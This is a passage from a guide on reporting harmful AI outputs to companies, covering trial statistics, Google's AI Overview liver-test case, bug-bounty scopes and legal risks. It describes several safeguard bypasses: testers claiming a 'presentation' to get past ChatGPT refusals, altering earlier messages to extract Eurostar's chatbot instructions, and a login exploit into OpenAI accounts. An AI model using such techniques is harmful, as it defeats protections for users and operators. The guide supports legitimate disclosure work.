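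The finder can fill in the policy entry more easily by looking beyond the rules for chatbots. For example, Google's search guidelines set a higher standard for topics that could significantly affect people's health or safety, and someone reporting a bad medical summary can cite that.

Pancreatic Cancer UK gave a good example of the two entries on harm in Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a set of complaints that British health organisations compiled in 2025. An AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity explained that many of them need such foods to keep their weight up, and that patients who lose too much weight may be unable to have treatment. An analyst with no medical training can understand from that explanation who would be hurt and how.

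Proof that somebody has already been hurt is much rarer. The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* covers a survey of its members later that year. Almost half of the 62 organisations that replied had seen errors about their subject in AI summaries, but fewer than one in ten had evidence of affected users. This may be because nobody is in a position to collect such evidence. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform. A finder will usually have to describe the harm she expects and say plainly that she has not observed it.

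### Evidence to leave alone

A finder must never collect, keep or pass on child sexual abuse material, whether real or AI-generated. Possessing it or attaching it to a report can be a crime, even for someone who only wants to document a flaw. Longpre and colleagues point out that image and video generators are especially prone to this kind of failure. Yet of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's form gave submitters guidance on it. Google's bug programme sends researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

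Anyone who comes across such an image should stop testing at once and should not try to reproduce it, take a screenshot or send it to the company, a colleague or a journalist. She can write down when it appeared and in which product, and should then contact the organization that handles such material in her country, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follow its instructions. The advice below about repeated trials does not apply here.

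Someone who finds a security vulnerability that exposes strangers' conversations should avoid reading them. She can usually prove the flaw with two accounts of her own. If a chatbot has produced instructions that would help somebody build a weapon, she should describe the answer to the company in general terms and ask for a secure channel before she sends the text.

### How many trials are enough

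Suppose the researcher asks her cleaning question 40 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets the dangerous advice 6 times. The observed rate is 15%, but another 40 trials might easily give 4 harmful answers or 9, so she should also report a range. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 29%.

This interval contains every underlying rate that could fairly easily have produced six harmful answers in 40. At a true rate of 7% she would expect about three, and six is near the top of what chance normally produces. At 29% she would expect between 11 and 12, and six is near the bottom. Rates outside the interval would require unusual luck. (Statisticians call this version the Wilson interval, and many free calculators offer it.)

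The company then announces a fix. She asks another 40 times and gets no harmful answers. Something has probably changed, because if the fix had done nothing and the six bad answers were scattered at random over all 80 trials, the chance that all six would fall in the first 40 is about 1%. But she can't conclude that the flaw is gone. If the chatbot still gave the dangerous advice 7% of the time, she would have a slightly more than 5% chance of seeing 40 clean answers in a row, which is just above the conventional cutoff for ruling that rate out.

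If the harmful answer has a probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Forty clean trials are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is under 1%, she needs about 3/0.01, or 300, clean trials. If one harmful answer turns up, she needs about 470 trials in total. She should choose the number of trials before she starts, because a tester who stops whenever the results look good will tend to stop after a lucky run.

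How low the failure rate has to be depends on the harm and on how many people ask. If ten thousand people ask each week, a 1% rate would mean a hundred dangerous answers a week. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, which is tedious for one person with a free account but easy for the company. The researcher can reasonably ask the company how many trials it ran and what it counted as a failure.

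This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the service stores an answer and shows it to everyone who types the same words, 40 repeats within an hour may amount to a single trial. Spreading the repeats over several days and accounts helps. A researcher who knows that the company has announced a fix may also mark doubtful answers more leniently. She can avoid this by asking a colleague to mark the old and new answers in mixed order, without their dates.

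The figures also apply only to the exact question she asked. Three hundred clean answers to it provide very little evidence about reworded versions, where many fixes fail.

### How companies change behaviour

A company that accepts a report about a model's answers has roughly five things it can do, and it may combine them.

| Fix | What the company does | Where the flaw can survive |
|---|---|---|
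| Blocked phrases | Refuses, or shows no AI answer, when the input matches a list | Any wording or language missing from the list; products that do not use the list |
| Output filter | Runs a second program that checks each answer and stops the harmful ones | Indirect wording; languages the filter handles badly; products without the filter; a new model that phrases the advice differently |
| Changed instructions | Adds a rule to the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation | Long or unusual conversations, and languages in which the model follows the rule less reliably; products with other instructions; the next model, which may follow the rule less closely |
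| Retraining | Trains the model further on examples of better answers | Wordings and languages far from the examples; products that still run the old version; a later model trained without them |
| Withdrawn feature | Turns the feature off for some or all questions | Rewordings and languages outside a partial withdrawal; other products that answer the same question; a later relaunch |

Blocking phrases is the narrowest fix, and some prompts still worked in Copilot Designer after it was tried. Retraining changes the model itself, so it can correct responses to wordings that nobody reported, but it may also worsen answers that were fine before.

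When Common Sense Media's testers typed explicit statements of suicidal intent, AI Overviews responded appropriately 71% of the time. For indirect statements, the figure fell to roughly half. A company that tested only explicit statements would therefore overestimate how well it protects users. Google does not explain how it detects suicidal messages.

The differences between products were just as large. For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts that called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%. In the tests on psychosis, the figures were 47% and 89%. Although both features belong to the same company and appear on the same website, a retest that found no problems in one would have been weak evidence about the other.

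A fix can also replace one harmful result with another. When a user indirectly expressed suicidal thoughts, AI Mode gave no answer, only a list of links that included forums where people discuss such thoughts. A tester who counted only harmful AI text would have marked this as a success.

Occasionally an outsider can correct an AI answer without the company's help. The MS Society found an AI Overview that treated two separate forms of multiple sclerosis as stages of one disease. Because AI Overviews draw on web pages, the charity answered the question on one of its own pages, and the summary became correct. But its staff had found the error by chance, and the correction lasts only while Google keeps drawing on that page. The health company Bupa, for instance, found that Google's summary cited a dental website that had copied Bupa's article instead of citing the original.

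### The liver tests in Google's AI Overviews

In early 2025 the British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, noticed that Google gave a misleading summary to people who asked for the normal range for liver blood tests. It described the problem in a report that the Patient Information Forum and its partners compiled that May. The ranges were accurate only for adult men. Three of the summary's four sources were American and one was Indian, and the charity warned that the figures could differ from the correct ones by up to a factor of ten. Correct ranges could also mislead people, because some patients with serious liver disease have normal results and might feel reassured enough to skip a follow-up appointment.

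This flaw report explained the harm well but its method less fully. The charity gave the exact query and the countries its sources came from, but did not say how many searches it ran. That number would have been useful because the organisations found it virtually impossible to get the same answer twice, even with identical questions.

According to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the forum presented the report to Google in July 2025 and later worked with The Guardian on a series of articles. The first appeared at the beginning of January 2026. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 2 January. Besides the liver tests, The Guardian's reporters found a summary that listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the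 head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, called "completely wrong information". Search Engine Journal also quotes the head of information at the mental health charity Mind, who said that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

On 11 January The Guardian reported that Google had removed AI Overviews for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. The first search matches the query in the charities' report word for word. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced a summary. Google said it was reviewing these new examples.

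Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* reports that TechCrunch tried several of the queries hours after The Guardian's article and saw no AI Overviews, though Google still offered to answer in AI Mode. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that two days after The Guardian's article, the two original searches returned ordinary excerpts from websites. Because several outlets saw the same thing, it is fairly certain that Google withdrew the summaries for those two phrases. It is much harder to tell from a few searches whether Google had also dealt with the rewordings. If a summary appears only some of the time, a single search without one is very weak evidence that it is gone. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the summary could still appear in up to 95% of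 searches.

Google would not comment on individual removals. It told reporters that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. It also said it makes broad improvements where summaries miss context. Google was answering a narrower complaint than the charity's. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust had objected that the summaries listed numbers in bold without warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Even if every number were correct for somebody, such a list could still keep a sick person from seeing a doctor. A finder who writes only "the answer is wrong" makes it easy for Google to give the same reply, so she should state which warning is missing and what a reader would do without it.

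The coverage probably caused the removal. Google had known about the exact query for about six months, the misleading summary was still up when the reporters looked, and Google removed it within ten days of the first article. The forum had also sent its report to Britain's technology secretary and to Ofcom, the communications regulator, but neither is known to have pressed Google about liver tests. But Google left up summaries on cancer and mental health that experts had criticised, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* notes. At the end of January the British Liver Trust welcomed the change and warned that a differently worded question might still get a misleading summary.

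Since then the dispute has moved from single answers to the product as a whole. Another newspaper investigation found that warnings about possible errors in medical summaries appeared only after the user clicked "Show More", and in smaller text (summarised in Roya News, *Investigation Reveals New Risks for Google Users*). In May 2026 Google added a box at the bottom of every AI Overview that takes the user's next question into AI Mode, so retesting only the summaries now misses part of what people see. When Common Sense Media sent Google a draft of its assessment that summer, Google replied that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The testers did not verify these changes before publication and stressed that their findings did not depend on individual prompts. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google publicly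 disputed the assessment.

A formal legal demand did not produce a quick correction either. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes a Munich court's interim injunction of 28 May against Google over an AI Overview that falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google had not corrected the statement after a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Google can appeal the injunction.

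On 2 November 2026, a group of 115 British health organisations asked the government in a letter to get AI companies, regulators and patient groups to agree on minimum safety standards (Patient Information Forum, *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*). Hebditch's charity, now called Liver UK, signed the letter, and she said there were still "no consistent safeguards" to ensure that AI answers come from reliable sources (Liver UK, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest of the liver questions since January. Overall accuracy figures can't replace one, because an average could improve while the answers about liver tests stayed the same. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), for example, reports a study in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source.

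### Retesting, and when to call a flaw closed

A finder can run the following retest with the record she made at the start.

1. Ask the company what it changed, on what date, and in which products and model versions.
2. Before testing, write down the rate to rule out, the number of trials and what will count as a harmful answer.
3. Repeat the original question with the same product, settings and location, in a new conversation each time.
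4. Try at least ten rewordings, including indirect ones and the abbreviations that people actually type, and at least one other language. Record the results for each wording separately.
5. Ask the same questions in the company's other products.
6. Read what has replaced the harmful answer, and ask a few harmless questions on the same subject to see whether the fix blocks those too.
7. Repeat a shorter version after a month and whenever the company releases a new model.

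Separate records matter because an average can hide a complete failure. If she tries 30 wordings ten times each and one of them always produces the dangerous advice, the overall rate is only 3.3%. But ten clean trials of a single wording are still consistent with a rate of about 26%, so she should run more trials of any wording that looks doubtful.

The flaw is closed when the results for the original question and its variations meet the standard she set in advance, the replacement answers are safe, and this still holds when she repeats the test a month later. She should record the closure with its date, products and model version, and reopen the case if a later version fails. If only some of these conditions are met, a narrower label such as "less frequent" or "fixed for the reported wording" is more accurate. Based on the evidence from January 2026, the label for the liver-test flaw would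 have been "withdrawn for two searches, otherwise open".

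## Reporting to the company: scope, bounties and legal protection

Once the researcher has a dated transcript and a count of trials, she can send her finding to the company. Whether anyone there deals with it depends largely on the company's *scope*, the set of flaws it accepts reports about. Many AI companies have never published a scope, and the published ones often exclude dangerous advice from a model. The company's reporting terms may also limit what she can later tell a journalist, so she should read them before she submits anything.

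### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh, systematically studies how disclosure policies treat AI flaws. After merging duplicates from nine of the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, the researchers had a sample of 264 companies, from developers of large models to firms that build applications on them. They left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and a standard file in which websites publish security contacts. They also compared older versions of the policies that mentioned AI, up to August 2025.

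Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an e-mail address. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Another 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Model developers did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

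The 48 policies list particular AI flaws as in or out of scope 140 times. The table gives the counts for the main types. A system-level breach is one that violates an ordinary security goal, for example by letting someone reach another customer's data through a chatbot.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level breach | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
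| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages in the lower rows rest on very few policies. If one company changed its position on hallucination, the figure would double. The percentages also cover only companies that took a position. The three policies that explicitly accept jailbreaks make up about 1% of the whole sample. However, a company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, the programming tool, did not mention them, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

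Even so, the order of the rows shows that companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that could hurt them, for example by giving away a model that cost a lot to train. The cleaning advice falls under harmful output, where the acceptance rate was about half. The rate may be lower for advice of this kind, because the same row includes insecure output, which is closer to ordinary security.

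### The reasons for turning reports away

Eight companies excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable effect on security. This is correct by the usual definition of security, and security engineers may know nothing about the subject of a report, such as household chemicals, but someone else then has to handle it. Another eight companies, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, offered a separate form or address for AI issues, but no reward.

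Seven companies argued that the behaviour was to be expected of a language model. That argument is reasonable for a single wrong date in an answer about history. It is much less reasonable when the answer breaks a rule the company has published, because a company can promise to prevent behaviour that it expects.

Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and nobody else's. There is no victim when an adult tricks a chatbot into swearing, but users of Copilot Designer made sexual deepfakes of a woman who took no part in the session. Google's reasoning also depends on the user being the attacker, and the researcher with the cleaning question was not attacking the system.

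Reproducibility was a problem for five companies. Meta, for instance, excluded results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Policies need some reproducibility requirement, but a rate can be reproducible even if no single answer is, so a policy could ask finders for a count, such as six harmful answers in 40 trials.

OpenAI was one of two companies to object that these flaws cannot be fixed directly. This is probably the strongest argument against paying for every report. Thousands of differently worded prompts may expose the same weakness in a model, and paying a bounty for each would soon become absurd. But a company still needs to know about flaws that are hard to fix, and both Google and Microsoft have reduced harmful output without repairing the underlying model. OpenAI already pays for jailbreaks that concern biological weapons, although these are no easier to fix than others.

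Finally, four companies considered the risk low. GitHub said it accepted a low risk in exchange for a more usable product. The risk from any given flaw could be low, but that depends on how many people encounter it, which only the company knows.

### A mismatch with reported incidents

Piao, Li and Woods checked whether the policies covered the failures that reach the public. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 to companies in their sample, using the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents submitted by journalists, researchers and users. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies treated such content as in scope. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) made up less than 10%, though Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave them considerable attention in their policies.

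Some companies were often mentioned in types of incidents that their policies did not cover. OpenAI accounted for 26% of the mentions in misinformation incidents, and OpenAI's policy listed such problems as "strictly out of scope". Twitter (now X, where xAI's chatbot Grok answers users) accounted for 28% of the mentions in misuse incidents.

The database depends heavily on media reports, so it leaves out most flaws that companies fixed promptly. The policies themselves may therefore cause part of the mismatch. If people report security flaws through bounties and companies quietly fix them, the flaws left for newspapers will mostly be harmful answers. The 41% would then be a poor estimate of how common harmful content is among all AI failures, but the press would also be reporting flaws that companies have no channel to receive.

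### OpenAI's four routes

OpenAI now offers an outsider four main ways to report a flaw.

| Route | What it takes | Pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Silence requested until a fix |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans; other direct harm case by case | Up to $7,500 | Broadly the same rules as the security bounty |
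| Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology, from approved testers | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Content form and thumbs-down button | Harmful or illegal content | None | No agreement specific to the report |

OpenAI's security bug bounty programme opened in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about a dozen a month. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

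The November 2026 increase raised ordinary awards more than the maximum. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product can now earn a base award of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000. OpenAI multiplies the award for a well-documented report and adds a loyalty bonus for regular contributors. Under its policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company also aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days. The policy excludes model behaviour, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, and refers people to other channels.

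One such channel is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Despite the name, most of its listed categories involve an attacker. One category covers planted text that hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

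The cleaning advice fits none of the listed categories, but it could still qualify under an exception. OpenAI applies this case by case to flaws that give a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The danger to the user is clear enough to meet the first condition. To meet the second, the researcher would do best to propose something like a block on a few phrases, which is the narrowest and least reliable fix. Retraining the model on chemical safety would be more useful, but it is a less discrete step. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the top award requires a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue with recommended mitigations. Her 15% rate might not count as consistent.

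The fourth route, described on OpenAI's help page, is to press the thumbs-down button under an answer, choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts, or to fill in a web form. The page lists no response time. OpenAI also has a general feedback form, and people who use it agree that the company may use their submissions to train and evaluate its models. A report sent that way could conceivably improve the model without the sender finding out.

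The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the content form in September 2025. Its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, about suicide and eating disorders. In some messages they said the material was for a presentation, which helped get past refusals. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent a single reply in two weeks. It came after seven days and did not identify the report it was answering or mention any change to the model.

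The test shows how little someone who reports a problem may hear back, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did with the reports. Staff may have grouped the 20 submissions, which came from one account and concerned two conversations, and dealt with them together. CCDH also didn't repeat its questions afterwards to see whether the answers had changed. Even so, the girl would have had no way to tell whether anyone had read 19 of her 20 reports, whereas a security researcher can expect an acknowledgement within days.

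### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic separates security from behaviour in much the same way. It runs its security bounty through HackerOne. An older disclosure programme there, closed in May 2026, excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, and Anthropic asked people to e-mail reports of safety issues and jailbreaks instead. Its current page on voluntary commitments lists usersafety@anthropic.com for these reports. A finder can attach a full record of her trials to an e-mail, which she can't do through OpenAI's thumbs-down menu, but Anthropic does not promise on that page to reply by any date.

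Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks since 2024, when it invited selected testers to a programme with awards of up to $15,000. It asked everybody else to keep e-mailing safety reports with enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a second round in May 2025, which tested safety classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) that the company had not yet released. Anthropic then put up a form for anybody to report a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that consistently gets past the safeguards on many harmful questions.

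More recently, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 that could help people carry out cyberattacks. It also published a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, because developers had no common way to describe how dangerous one was. A similar scale for harmful advice would be useful, since a company that can't rank such reports can easily put off dealing with them.

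The Edinburgh researchers placed Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", companies that encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. As of August 2025, Google sent abuse risks to a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program and graded them by impact and probability. Microsoft published a severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company, mainly to change what it paid. Meta explained which factors would reduce an award. Active supporters could still have a narrow scope, as Google's and Meta's reasons for exclusion show. Someone who found a behavioural flaw still had to work out whether the company would see it as abuse, a security vulnerability or ordinary bad output.

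### How a bounty shapes what people find

Earlier research that Piao, Li and Woods cite suggests that security bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than hiring more staff. Bounties also direct people's attention to some problems when they could be looking for others.

Pay is the most obvious influence on what testers look for. A critical security hole in ChatGPT can earn four times as much as the best safety report before any bonus, and an exceptional one more than 13 times as much. Someone who tests for a living would need a much better chance of success to choose safety work. The gap may reflect the potential harm to OpenAI more than the potential harm to the public, but it is not universal. Of the 13 companies in the Edinburgh sample that published separate prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four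 paid less.

Narrow targets have a similar effect. OpenAI's biology programme originally asked for one prompt that would get answers to five set questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The test of success is unusually clear, and the company learns whether a particular safeguard holds, but it learns nothing about other questions or about a teenager's chat that has gone on for three weeks. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 in July and made the programme permanent, so testers have good reason to keep working on that one problem.

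Applicants to OpenAI's biology programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses who takes part. Vetting makes sense when a successful entry could help someone make a weapon, but less so for everyday harms, which a nurse or a patient charity may be best placed to find. The British Liver Trust noticed the problem with Google's liver-test summaries because its staff knew the subject, but they would probably not have qualified as experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it).

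AI may also make invitation-only programmes more common, because it has made plausible bug reports easy to write and companies have to read them all. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A company that restricts who can report in order to keep out junk will probably also exclude some first-time finders with a real flaw.

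### Confidentiality, and the option of going to the press

For anyone who might later want to talk to a journalist, the confidentiality terms matter more than the money. The biology programme has the strictest terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* states that the non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A tester who thought OpenAI had ignored a serious result could not publish the result, or her correspondence about it, without breaking the agreement. The public is safer when the prompts stay secret, but the ban on publishing correspondence mainly protects the company.

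Companies running ordinary security programmes ask finders to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. OpenAI asks finders not to share details while it works on a fix, and in return it treats the report as confidential. Its policy sets no date after which the finder may publish anyway. OpenAI also states that, for security incidents, anything sent through its encrypted reporting form "must be shared unconditionally", which a cautious finder could read as ruling out a disclosure deadline. Anthropic's bounty terms begin more generously, with full support for researchers' right to publish. But Anthropic then tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or any third party, including a reporter, until it has confirmed in writing that they may.

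Neither company accepts such terms when it finds a flaw in someone else's software. From January 2027, Anthropic gives other developers 30 or 45 days before disclosure, and OpenAI reserves the right to disclose without the vendor's consent. Both apparently see that a vendor with a veto over publication has little reason to hurry. They could give outsiders the same protection by adding to their own terms a date after which outsiders may publish.

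The researcher with the cleaning advice is freer to go to the press. Reporting through the thumbs-down menu earns her no money and requires no promise of silence, so she can call a newspaper the same day. This may be one reason why so many press stories concern behavioural flaws. If she has a choice of channel, it is safer to decide whether the bounty is worth the restriction before she submits, because it may be too late afterwards.

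### A security report that worked

*Hacking OpenAI*, by Hacktron researchers rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), describes how the security firm found a way into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 by combining two vulnerabilities. One was in the software that processed images uploaded to OpenAI's community forum, which another company, Discourse, hosted. The other was in how OpenAI let people use a single login for several services.

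The team broke into the forum early on 25 July and reported the break-in through OpenAI's bounty a few hours later. That afternoon they used an employee's access to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. This proved what an attacker could do, and the team didn't have to read anything secret. They added this to the report, wrote to friends at OpenAI and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side the same evening, about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and published an advisory on 28 July. OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September, and the team published its account on 13 September.

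The team did not need a newspaper, although it helped that they had friends to write to. OpenAI was also flexible about scope. It noted that testing on the forum was explicitly excluded and that it was paying only for the flaw in its own login system. The award looks small for access to a company's internal code. The November increase did not change it, because OpenAI topped up only awards made in the previous 30 days.

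A report about the cleaning advice would probably have fared worse in the same queue than Hacktron's report of the login flaw. An engineer could confirm Hacktron's report at once from the proposed code change, without running dozens of trials. The flaw exposed OpenAI's own secrets, so any delay would have harmed the company rather than an outsider. Engineers could also fix the login system in an afternoon and check that the attack no longer worked, which they could hardly do with a model's advice.

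Hacktron's experience is good evidence that OpenAI can respond within hours when a flaw is plain, someone's job to fix and dangerous to the company. It is only weak evidence about the content form, where possibly none of these conditions holds. The finder can make a behavioural report more like a security report, chiefly by including a clear test, a measured failure rate and the exact rule the answer breaks, but can't do much about whom the flaw harms.

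### Accounts, terms of service and the law

Testing a chatbot for harmful answers often means asking for something the company forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company can close the accounts of researchers who break its terms or take them to court. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

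The most likely penalty for someone who only types questions into a chatbot is probably losing their account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, answers and uploads. The usual result is a warning or a refusal, and OpenAI says it bans people only in a very limited set of cases. But an automated system may not be able to tell a tester who asks about suicide 300 times from a person in danger or one with bad intentions. A ban would also prevent the tester from checking later whether the flaw was fixed.

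Sending the evidence to support staff can also be risky. OpenAI welcomes good-faith reports of harmful content, but its rules for support channels forbid attempts to make people or systems bypass security controls, and people who break them can lose access to its products. Pasting a working jailbreak into a support chat could be mistaken for such an attempt. It is safer to describe the jailbreak and offer to send the prompt to a named person.

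Criminal law is a more serious risk for people who break into systems. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act does much the same. Hacktron's researchers entered other people's accounts and depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The researcher with the cleaning question used her own account as any customer would, so her risk under these laws is much lower.

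Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy's definition refers to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it is unclear whether it covers someone who probes a chatbot for racist or medically dangerous answers. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, and a company can still sue.

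The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, though there is an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against adding one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts and not from the copyright rule. This suggests that the terms of service are the more important problem.

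Few AI researchers seem to have ended up in court, so the main effect of all this may be on what people choose to test. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who picked milder topics, delayed publication or shared results only with close contacts. They also heard that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. These are the impressions of researchers who would benefit from more protection, and nobody has counted the studies that were never done. Still, the impressions are consistent, and researchers who need the same account for future projects have a reason to be careful.

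### Safe harbor since 2024

Under the 2024 proposal, companies would make two commitments. A *legal* safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules, and a *technical* safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop bad actors from calling themselves researchers, companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for people, or offer suspended users a transparent appeal.

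Legal protection has become fairly common among companies that mention AI in their policies. By August 2025, 67% of those policies contained a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention AI. Such a clause normally protects only research that follows the policy. If the policy excludes harmful output, a person who tests for it may get neither a reward nor legal protection.

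HackerOne's records now distinguish a "gold standard" safe harbor for security research from one for AI research. Anthropic's older disclosure programme had the security safe harbor, but the entry for AI research was empty when the programme closed. The programme also gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This protection is better than none, but the company decides whether it applies to research that may embarrass it.

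The technical half of the proposal is harder to put into a policy document. Legal staff can promise not to sue, but an automated filter may still close a tester's account. Preventing or reversing that would require a list of approved testers that the filter checks, or a person who can restore accounts quickly.

### Eurostar and the accusation of blackmail

Companies with a published disclosure programme may still be rude to researchers who report flaws. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found four flaws in train operator Eurostar's customer service chatbot. The chatbot checked only the latest message for safety, so a user could alter earlier ones and make it reveal its hidden instructions. It also did not check that a conversation belonged to the person using it, which might have let an attacker insert text into someone else's chat.

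Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* gives the firm's account of what followed. The firm sent its first report on 11 June 2025 and heard nothing. It kept chasing, and reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar had apparently been handing the intake of such reports over to an outside contractor at the time and had no record of this one. At some point in the exchange, Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail. Eurostar had patched the flaws by the time the firm published its findings on 22 December.

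We have only one side's account, so the exact words that provoked the accusation are uncertain. A manager who has never heard of coordinated disclosure may mistake a deadline for extortion, particularly if the message arrives on LinkedIn from a stranger who sells security services. The missing report would have made things worse, because Eurostar's staff may have thought that the first contact was a threat.

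A finder can make this reading less likely by using the company's published channel first and keeping proof that she did, so that a later message to an executive can refer to the earlier report by date. It also helps to ask for no money outside an advertised bounty and to offer no paid services in the same correspondence. If she sets a deadline, she can explain that she sets one for every company, link to a public description of the practice, and say that payment would not change the date.

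## Coordinators, incident databases and regulators

If the company ignores or rejects the report, the researcher can take it to an outside body. Coordinators pass reports on, incident databases record what went wrong, and regulators can require a company to hand over documents or make changes, or fine it.

### Who passes reports on, and who records them

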